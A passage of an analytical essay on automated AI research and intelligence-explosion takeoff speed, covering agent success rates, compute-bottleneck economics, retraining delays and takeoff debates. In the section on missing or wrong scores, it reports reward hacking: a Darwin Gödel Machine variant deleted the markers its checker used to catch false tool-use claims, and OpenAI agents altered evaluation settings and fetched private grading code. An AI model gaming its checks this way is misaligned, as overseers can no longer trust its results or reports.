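OpenAI had explained the basic method two months earlier, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier examined real sessions between researchers and agents and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person, and left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. In that earlier data, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI updated the method for the November report, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

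The rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate, and OpenAI warned that changes in this choice may explain part of the improvement (Infobae, 2026). Researchers may have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, which would exaggerate the improvement, or may have started to trust agents with harder tasks, which would hide some of it.

A success rate of 46 percent would be less of a problem if a test reliably caught the failures. If attempts were independent, three attempts would produce at least one success 84 percent of the time. In practice, an agent that has failed once is more likely to fail again. TechRadar reports that agents also return work that looks finished but contains mistakes, so people have to check it closely. Karpathy's agent could fail 97 percent of the time without causing trouble, because a five-minute test separated the good changes from the bad.

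Researchers still value the agents highly. When OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff.

### Figures from other laboratories

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Data Science Dojo, citing the June 2026 system card (the model's safety and capability report), says Claude Mythos 5 made it nearly 70 times as fast, so gains on this test hadn't levelled off by then. Mythos Preview also completed two of three research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours, according to Forecasting AI Futures'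 *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

Results on everyday work are much less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared OpenAI's data with a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Agents at OpenAI succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and agents at Google only on tasks that take about 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests.

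The two kinds of result are compatible. In Anthropic's speed test, the agent has a fixed goal and can time its code after every change, so it can keep trying until something works. Researchers often make requests without specifying what would count as success, and the agent may have no way to check whether it has succeeded.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any measured area. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and heard that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating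 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, along with METR's warning that fully autonomous work may soon play a larger role.

### When the score is missing or wrong

The loop can't start until someone has decided what to measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months working out goals, hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at only 29 percent of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluation. So agents are much better at using tests than at making them. If each skill needs its own test, as the market for practice tasks suggests, people still have a lot of tuning work they can't yet hand over to AI.

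Some research has no obvious score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, tested agents on the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them on the basis of poor data, and they abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day. When they found problems while reviewing their own work, they added caveats instead of trying something else.

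Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But the agents' main failure was giving up on a good idea after one bad result, and a strict keep-or-discard rule would encourage this. A new component may need many adjustments before it beats the old one.

A tuner can also raise the score without improving the system. Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the researchers' checking program used to detect false claims. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, agents at the company went further in July 2026, changing evaluation settings and retrieving private grading code. OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with much tighter restrictions.

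Luck can mislead even an honest tuner. Training runs that differ only in their random starting points get slightly different scores, so in 700 experiments some useless changes will look like improvements. Karpathy's test on a larger model was a useful safeguard, since 20 such changes would be unlikely to have saved 11 percent there.

Improvements can also interfere with one another. Suppose one agent finds that larger updates help, another finds that a new optimiser helps, and both test their changes on the old model. If the new optimiser already makes larger updates, the two changes together may overshoot. Such overlaps explain why the combined gain in the study by Gundlach and colleagues was so much smaller than the separate gains implied. Autoresearch avoids the problem by testing each change on top of all the changes it has already kept, but this means the experiments have to run one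 after another. Many agents working in parallel would be faster, but someone would have to test their discoveries in combination, and twenty changes form 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets.

### Better settings or new components

An agent that can only adjust existing components would be useful during a takeoff but might run out of improvements. Karpathy's agent mostly found adjustments. It corrected his oversights, such as a missing multiplier in one calculation, and changed the optimiser's settings. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave itself scaffold tools that were new to that system, but people had already built similar ones elsewhere.

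*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) argues from 10,000 experiments by language-model agents that the agents do more than adjust numbers. However, it treats research as a search through a structured set of possible configurations, and an agent can find an excellent combination of known parts without inventing any. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, Qwen did much better when it could rewrite the code than when it could only choose settings, so at least some of its useful changes were outside the list of 14 settings.

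AlphaEvolve is clearer evidence of invention. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needed 49. This was a new algorithm rather than a new setting for an existing one, although the problem had an exact measure of success that a computer could check instantly.

Agents may also be getting better at choosing what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice about what to do next, and asked various models for the next step. Another model, which was shown how the work had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's answer 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The test favors the models because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the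 human choice was poor, but the results still show improvement from one model to the next.

In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents designed their own studies of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

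OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the important ideas in its models. Infobae reports that they attributed every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change.

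## What limits the pace once AI does the tuning

Suppose AI systems become better than people at every part of the tuning loop, including choosing what to try, and millions of copies work on it day and night. Trials would still take time and computing power. A model trained as one piece might need retraining before it benefited from a discovery. If AI could speed up most components but not all, the slow ones could hold back the rest.

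### More researchers, the same chips

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a formula called the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Applied to AI research, it gives the pace of software progress, *Y*, from the amount of research labour, *L*, and the amount of computing, *K*. With equal weights on the two inputs, and today's values all set to 1, it is:

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

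The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace computing. If σ is 1 or more, enough extra labour can raise the pace to any level. If σ is below 1, the pace has a ceiling, however many researchers there are and however clever they may be. The table shows the pace when computing stays fixed and only labour grows:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
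|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

The ceiling rises from 2 to 32 as σ goes from 0.5 to 0.83, so a modest error in σ can change the forecast from a slow takeoff to a fast one. The weights matter almost as much. At σ = 0.83, the ceiling is about 410 if computing has a weight of 0.3 and about 6 if it has a weight of 0.7. Nobody has measured these weights for AI research, so equal weights are a guess. If a laboratory's stock of chips has grown much faster than its staff, it may be short of good researchers, and extra labour would then help more than the table suggests.

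Epoch AI borrowed a figure from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital is about 0.7. It argued that a value like this would stop an explosion in AI software before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research directly, using figures on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, a firm that can easily replace staff with computing should buy much more computing per employee. The laboratories did this, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies no ceiling.

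But training runs grew enormously over the same years. A researcher who wants to know whether an idea works in the largest models may have to test it on a model close to their size, and these tests became more expensive even as each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing, their estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they get more experiments.

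The two estimates come from the same 27 observations, and the data are rough. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research to training computing for only one company in one year, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. I would take their results as showing how much the estimate of σ depends on what counts as an experiment, not as a measurement of σ.

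### Can thinking replace experiments?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that estimates from manufacturing exaggerate the compute bottleneck. (A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress from AI improving AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed.) The studies behind those estimates mostly observed firms whose ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two. An explosion would change that ratio by factors of thousands, far outside the range in which anyone has tested the formula.

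The studies also counted workers but didn't account for what would happen if they got smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Smarter researchers could also choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. In AI research, small experiments can predict the results of large ones, but a washing-machine factory has no equivalent.

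Firms also reorganise when one input becomes abundant. The Stanford economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is why capital seems to limit production less over decades than over a year or two. People need years to invent new ways of working, but Forethought thinks fast AI systems might need only days or weeks.

Forethought's most direct reply is to the claim that algorithmic progress depends on near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If they were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it didn't. This is a good argument, but the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, runs couldn't keep growing, and this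 source of progress would run out.

Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Computing would then do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop it later. It puts the chance of at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training computation within a year, without more hardware, at 10 to 40 percent. ("Effective" computation counts an algorithm that halves the work as equal to twice as many chips.)

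### When each trial takes a long time

More chips don't always help, because some trials take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated search on a version of Kauffman's NK landscape with 100 parts. In Luuk's model, intelligence affects which trial comes next but not how long a trial takes. The best searcher, which never wasted a trial if a useful one was available, finished after an average of 9.4 units of time when each trial took one unit, and 902 when each took 100. The second landscape was also more rugged, so trial time may not explain the whole gap.

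The time needed to test a change to AI software varies widely with the size of the model. Karpathy's agent needed five minutes to test a change to a tiny model, whereas training a leading model takes about three months. How quickly an AI could tune itself therefore depends on how many questions can be answered by experiments on small models.

### Retraining the whole model

A developer who finds a better way to train a language model may have to train a new model from the beginning to get the full benefit, because the existing model learned its parameters by the old method. By contrast, a programmer who improves a spreadsheet's sorting routine can install the new version the same afternoon.

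Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates in two ways how much retraining would delay the acceleration of AI progress. The first uses the fact that a developer can spend an efficiency gain either on training a smarter model or on training an equally good one faster. Forethought's central guess is that, without retraining, software quality must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, developers need a sixth doubling to halve the length of the training run. Acceleration therefore takes about 20 percent longer, provided that developers can keep shortening training runs.

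The other estimate imagines that AI takes over research suddenly, while a training run still takes 100 days. Half the computing goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuous retraining. For one typical set of assumptions, the resulting explosion runs its course in 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. If training runs have already come down to 30 days, it takes 10 months. (In the calculation, an explosion has "run its course" when capability becomes infinite. In reality it would hit some other limit first.)

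The delay from retraining depends mostly on how much warning developers get. If AI takes over their work gradually, training runs will probably get shorter as it does, and retraining will add little delay by the time it matters. Even if AI takes over that work suddenly, retraining would stretch a takeoff of several months to about a year. Some improvements, such as better scaffolds and more efficient ways to run a finished model, avoid the delay, though results from the Darwin Gödel Machine suggest that they can't replace better models indefinitely.

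In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) studies this kind of delay more generally. He defines the generation time as the time needed to go once round the loop in which AI improves AI. He proves that if improvement comes in separate steps, capability can reach infinity on a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however much progress each step brings. Many models instead treat improvement as continuous and imply that capability could reach infinity on a particular date.

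For example, suppose each generation of AI is twice as good as the last, the first takes eight months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. An infinite number of generations would fit into 16 months. Now suppose that no generation can take less than one month. The fourth generation arrives after 15 months, and from then on there is one a month. Capability never becomes infinite, but it still grows a thousandfold in 21 months, so a takeoff can be fast even with a minimum generation time.

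Ord also warns against judging the speed of an intelligence explosion by its fastest feedback loop. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but a better method of pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's best chip-making machines might take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out soon if everything else stays the same.

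### The slowest component

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that when one part of a self-improving system gets better at improving itself, the other parts generally become bottlenecks. His example was science, which produces tools and knowledge that scientists use to do more science. The number of scientists and their resources have grown exponentially, but in his view discoveries have come at a roughly steady rate.

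Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect when the parts of a job take place one after another. Suppose a project consists of ten parts that take equal time, and AI makes nine of them 20 times faster. The time needed falls to 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 0.145 of the original, so the whole project runs 6.9 times faster. If the nine parts took no time at all, it would run 10 times faster and no more. (This is the CES formula again, with σ = 0.5 and weights equal to each part's share of the time.)

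Whether a system with more components is harder to speed up depends on how the components combine. If the work is divided among many small components, some will almost certainly be impossible to speed up, but they will usually limit the whole system only mildly. Suppose each component does an equal share of the work and has a 1 in 100 chance of being impossible to speed up. A system of ten components probably has no such component, but if it has one, its maximum speed-up is 10. A system of 10,000 will almost certainly have about a hundred of them, but they account for only about 1 percent of the work, so its maximum speed-up is about 100.

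That reasoning fails if one bad component can ruin the result. Charles Jones studied this problem in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011). A factory needs electricity, transport, spare parts and security, and a failure in any of them can stop production, however good the rest are. Charles Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones later applied similar reasoning to AI, arguing that growth may depend on what is essential but hard to improve. For example, if software makes up 2 percent of an economy and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between software and everything else is 0.5, an unlimited supply of free software raises total output by only about 2 percent.

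*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how such a bottleneck could look inside an AI laboratory. Suppose training depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency rises quickly at first. But as the improved algorithm uses a shrinking share of the computation, improving it further barely raises overall efficiency, and progress stalls unless AI starts speeding up the other one too. The paper calls this pattern a growth spurt.

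The best reply is that AI systems can work on whichever component is slowing the project most. In the example with ten parts, the unchanged part's share of the total time rises from 10 percent to 69 percent once the other nine speed up, which gives a strong reason to work on it. Making it just five times faster would raise the whole project's speed-up from 6.9 times to 15 times.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a version of this reply into a model of AI research. The model treats research tasks as complements (σ between them is below 1), and at first only humans can do some of them. The share that only humans can do shrinks as AI becomes more capable, so a bottleneck that looks permanent at one level of ability may disappear at the next. The model doesn't include shortages of computing for experiments or training, so it can't show whether those would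 become the bottleneck instead.

Redirecting effort to a slow component helps most when it was slow because few people had worked on it. It helps less if the component needs a long physical test, if nobody knows how to score it, or if there is no data to learn it from. Agents' uneven results at OpenAI suggest that writing good tests may be one of the slow parts, although these results are success rates and don't measure how much agents speed up the work.

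A lack of data is the bottleneck that most resembles skill-by-skill tuning, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines it at length. Today's models learn about the Transformer from a vast number of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs. If AI invents something better, no such material will exist, and models that need many examples will understand the new method less well than the old one. Developers also use human experts to improve their data, but these experts can't demonstrate superhuman work.

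Tom Davidson, whose work on takeoff now appears at Forethought, treats both problems as delays that recur at every step. If each step would have been shorter than the last, progress still accelerates when every step takes 50 percent longer. Forethought accepts that a lack of data for particular skills might significantly delay the automation of AI research, which would lengthen the early phase, but would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion itself.

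### Takeoff models with many tasks

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model already included gradual automation. It divides cognitive work into many tasks, which AI learns one after another as effective compute grows. The tasks AI can't yet do limit progress, but people whose tasks have been automated can move to them. If AI takes over 90 percent of the work and the same number of people share the other tenth, each remaining task gets ten times as much human effort as before, so progress speeds up well before AI can do everything. Davidson defined takeoff as the period in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent, and his central estimate for its length was about three years.

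Forethought's later model begins once AI can do all the research. Its most important parameter, *r*, is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. The median estimate of 1.2 comes from a chain of adjustments:

- Research on image recognition suggests 1.4.
- Better training also makes AI smarter, not just cheaper, which doubles this to 2.8.
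- Improvements made after pretraining raise it to about 4.
- A fixed supply of computing for experiments lowers it to 3.
- The loss of new discoveries that come from larger and larger training runs lowers it to 1.7.
- The easiest improvements will be gone by the time AI takes over, which leaves 1.2.

A slightly different judgement at any of these steps could move the result across 1, and Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects this. The model also assumes σ equals 1, so it has no hard ceiling of the kind in the first table. It does include a limit on how good software can become, but that limit is also a guess.

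*r* depends on the tuning burden. In the model by McNerney and colleagues, each doubling of the number of attempts halves a technology's cost 1/(γ*d*∗) times, where *d*∗ measures coupling and γ measures the difficulty of improving one component. The number of halvings plays roughly the same role as *r*, so if each change disturbs twice as many components, *r* falls by half.

A simplified version of Forethought's model can show how much this matters. One run sets *r* at 1.2 for a low tuning burden, and the other sets it at 0.6 for a high one. In both runs, AI research starts at eight times its recent speed, so the first doubling of software takes 11 days instead of three months. Each later doubling takes 2^(0.3(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last. The 0.3 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work and for the limited supply of computing. In the model, a year of recent AI progress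 corresponds to eight doublings.

| | Low tuning burden (*r* = 1.2) | High tuning burden (*r* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the first doubling | 11 days | 11 days |
| Length of the 24th doubling | 5 days | 9 months |
| Time to make three years' worth of recent progress | 6 months | 5.6 years |
| Time to make six years' worth | 9 months | More than 160 years |

Six years' worth of progress is a million-fold increase in effective computation. One estimate cited by Forethought is that this might turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones. They arrive within a year if the burden is low, but if it is high, progress falls back to its old speed after 15 doublings and keeps slowing, so further advances would depend on getting more chips.

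This simplified version leaves out the limit on software quality. With Forethought's central guess for that limit included, three years' worth of progress takes about 7 months in the first run and 12 years in the second. Six years' worth takes a little over two years even with the low burden.

As with Bostrom's recalcitrance, the growth of the tuning burden matters more here than its initial size, because Forethought bases the starting speed on recent progress, which already reflects the number of components developers have to tune today.

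Using the full ranges for its parameters, Forethought gives about a 60 percent chance that the explosion will compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it will compress more than ten. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, although it has been rising.

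### 2027 or 2040

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, expects the threshold to be close. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) began to base the project's forecasts partly on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The update estimates how fast that speedup is doubling and extrapolates to the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

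In November the group revised its forecasts much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its past rate, five months earlier than in their scenario. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

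Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040. These forecasts aren't for exactly the same milestone, and full automation also requires AI to master the slowest jobs, but the gap is far too large for definitions alone to explain.

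Forecasters seem to disagree most about how much the computing available for experiments limits progress. As Forethought notes, Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion could improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten. Researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought that having a tenth of the computing would slow their work by only 40 percent. AI 2027 estimated that superhuman AI researchers would make software progress 417 times as fast. With equal weights in the CES formula, a speedup that large is possible only if σ is about 0.9 or higher. At the value of σ that Epoch took from manufacturing, the maximum speedup is between five and six times.

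The evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast can't settle this disagreement, because a speed-up of 1.7 is below the ceiling in every row of the first table. With ten times as much research labour, the pace would be 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and 3.2 at σ = 1, and METR's estimate is too uncertain to distinguish between the two. The predictions differ enough to test only at higher speeds. If AI made research ten times as fast without a large increase in chips, it would be hard to argue that experiments limit AI research as strongly as machinery limits a factory.

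## How a many-part design could make takeoff faster

A design with many components usually takes more work to build, but it can also make takeoff shorter or more sudden. Suppose human-level AI needs 20 components and is useless if any one is missing. If researchers finish one component a year, they will have no useful system for the first 19 years and a human-level one at the end of the twentieth.

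Bostrom describes a similar case in "The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion," chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes that if programmers lack only one key insight, the AI might go from below human level to far above it when they find that insight, without passing through the levels in between.

The jump could be large because people keep improving the other components while they look for the missing one. Suppose an AI has ten components and is only as good as the worst of them. On a scale where 100 is human level, nine components each score 300 and the tenth scores 20. If engineers improve the tenth by 10 points a month, the AI reaches human level after eight months and triples its score in the next 20 months. If all ten components had stood at 100 when the AI reached human level, the same engineers, working on one at a time, would have needed almost 17 years to triple its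 score. Uneven progress therefore makes takeoff faster because engineers do more of the work before the AI reaches human level.

### A general reasoner among specialists

Bostrom's other example is an AI with two subsystems, one with techniques for particular kinds of problem and one that can reason about anything. As long as the general subsystem gives worse answers than the specialised one, improving it adds nothing to the AI's performance. Once its answers are better, the whole AI improves as fast as the general subsystem does.

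Suppose the specialised techniques score 60, while the general subsystem starts at 10 and gains 5 points a month. The AI's score stays at 60 for ten months and then climbs by 5 points a month. It reaches human level (100) in month 18 and 200 in month 38.

A participant in Grace's reading group, *Superintelligence 6*, objected that Bostrom had only shown how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high. The general subsystem, the participant argued, was as easy to improve before it overtook the specialised one as it was afterwards. In the example, going from 100 to 200 takes 20 months with or without the specialised techniques, so the techniques shorten the warning but not the takeoff.

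Tomasik doubts that the developers would miss the warning, because they would measure the general subsystem constantly. Something like Bostrom's example has since happened. In 2020, specialised programs beat GPT-3 at many tasks, and later general models overtook the specialised programs. But OpenAI had published GPT-3's scores while the model was still behind, so outsiders as well as the developers could follow its successors' progress.

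### Half-finished minds

Tomasik's main reply to the missing-component argument is that evolution rarely produces systems that need all their components at once. Each step normally has to be useful to the animal that inherits it, so human intelligence probably developed gradually, and partial versions of it should work too. He expects developers to fill the gaps in partial systems with human labour and narrow programs, and to sell these systems until they have something more general.

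Tomasik gives a similar reply to another of Bostrom's examples, an AI that learns to read as well as a ten-year-old and then masters the Library of Congress within weeks. He asks why an earlier version that could read like a six-year-old wouldn't already have read the same books. Language models have developed as he suggested. Developers trained GPT-2 on a large collection of web pages in 2019, when models were still poor readers.

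Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also expects useful partial systems, because many people work on anything that is economically important. In 2022 he predicted that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a median guess of about $1 trillion. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, so it may soon be possible to check his prediction. If AI doubled the pace of research while producing far less value elsewhere, that would be evidence against his view that takeoff will be gradual.

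However, engineers who copy a finished design don't have to follow the order in which it evolved. A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* compared this to copying a steam engine, which inventors developed step by step from cruder machines that worked. But someone who takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

This is a good reply if people build AI by copying the brain. It applies less well to language models, because their developers, like evolution, mostly need each step to be useful. They usually add one change at a time to a working system and keep the changes that help.

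### A tipping point

A many-part design could also have a tipping point. Early AI may be able to improve only some of its own components, so it makes rapid progress on those and then runs out of improvements. If it can improve enough of them, progress continues without people. Yudkowsky compares this to a self-sustaining chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Suppose each component that AI can work on adds 0.12 to the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. With eight components, an improvement leads to 0.96 more, and the chain dies out after about 25 improvements in total. With nine, each leads to 1.08 more, and the chain can go on indefinitely. The ninth component could set off an explosion even though it adds no more than any of the other eight.

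Christiano disagrees, because people are already working on the components that AI can't improve. Humans and AI together can therefore keep progress accelerating well before AI can do everything. He thinks the current pace of research is a reasonable basis for forecasting takeoff, and that automating one more component isn't a special event.

But people may not be able to keep up. Suppose research consists of nine equal parts, and AI does eight of them 100 times as fast as people can. The whole process is only 8.3 times as fast as before, because the human part takes up 93 percent of the time. If AI then learns to do the ninth part equally fast, the whole process becomes 100 times as fast as it was originally. The part that held research back therefore also makes the final acceleration more sudden. The jump would be smaller if AI took over the ninth part gradually.

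### Changing one part at a time

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that an AI with a scaffold might improve itself faster than a single large network. Programmers, or the AI itself, can rewrite the scaffold's code and try it out quickly. Millidge thought a large network is more like hardware, because improving it can mean training a successor.

Suppose an AI tests a change to its scaffold every six hours, and each change makes the AI 0.5 percent better. After 90 days and 360 changes, the AI would be six times as good. A developer who retrained a large network once in that time and doubled its ability would be far behind. But if only one change in 30 worked, which is close to the success rate of Karpathy's agent, the AI would be just 6 percent better.

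Learned components can sometimes be replaced separately too. Millidge's example was LoRAs, small sets of extra parameters that change how a large model behaves. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion download LoRAs made by other people and mix them in different proportions, and the combinations mostly work as expected. One of Millidge's readers pointed out that knowledge can also be stored outside the network. AI systems could write up new theories in papers and textbooks, and other systems could use the theories just by reading about them.

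Millidge still expected a slow takeoff, partly because the best systems were large networks that seemed hard to improve quickly. The Darwin Gödel Machine supports this caution, because newer language models soon brought much larger gains than it had. Avoiding retraining may not save much time either. In the typical case that Forethought calculated, it would save less than a year.

Another reader replied to Millidge that progress would be slow only until AI could do open-ended research by itself. The reader argued that an AI thinking 20 to 100 times as fast as people could do at least 20 to 100 years' worth of research in a year. That argument depends on thinking speed rather than on replaceable components, and slow experiments would weaken it.

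### Many services, no self-improving agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that AI progress could speed itself up without any single system that improves itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he described AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks. One service might translate documents while another tests software. Some of these tasks are part of AI research, so better services help people develop new ones, and eventually services could do this development too.

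In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 EA Global talk, Drexler said this could happen incrementally, as developers quickly adopted each advance. The technology as a whole would then advance "at AI speed", even if each service in it did a narrow job.

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) of the report concluded that takeoff would be less explosive, because each research service would be good at certain problems but people would still have to combine the results into something new. In theory, someone could automate every part of AI research, but Alexander thought this would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. That view now looks wrong, since OpenAI tracks how many research tasks its agents complete without help, from monitoring training runs to writing code.

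Drexler's account of how AI would contribute has held up better. In October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the company had reached the stage of "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", as Béchard reported in Scientific American. In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler still considers automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. His examples include language models that generate training data for other language models.

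Barnett gave his trillion-dollar example while objecting to Drexler's report, which had neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. If adapting a shared model is much cheaper than training a new one for every service, most services will probably descend from a few such models. This speeds up takeoff in Drexler's picture because a better shared model can improve thousands of services at once, but it also slows takeoff because developers have to train that model first.

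### Slack that nobody has used

Hand-built components may have a lot of room for improvements that nobody has had time to make. If three engineers look after 200 components, most of the components will get little attention. The first AI that can do the engineers' job might go through all 200 in a week.

How much the whole system gains depends on how its components combine. Suppose AI makes each of 100 components 5 percent better. If each component does a hundredth of the work, the system becomes 5 percent more efficient. If each one affects the efficiency of everything else, the gains multiply, and the system becomes about 130 times as efficient.

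In practice, gains of this second kind overlap. The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested in small models came from about a decade of research, but they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. A 130-fold gain from retuning the details of a language model therefore looks unlikely.

Even a tenfold gain in efficiency would matter a lot. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes compares three estimates of how quickly language models become more efficient, which imply that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that pace, a tenfold gain takes about two years. An AI that found it in a month would cause a sudden jump, but it could use up that room for improvement only once.

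Comparisons between laboratories show that such slack can exist. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek-V3 still performed strongly. Its developers had changed several components, including the attention mechanism and the precision of the numbers used in training, and had adopted a mixture-of-experts design. A capable AI might have found these savings sooner than the human team did.

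The first models to reach a new level of ability may leave the most room for improvement. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages the data, with a wide range of uncertainty. One reader objected that the result depends largely on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used enormous amounts of computation to make up for poor algorithms. That makes the estimate a poor guide to normal progress. But if the first human-level AI is built the same way, it will leave a lot of room for quick improvement.

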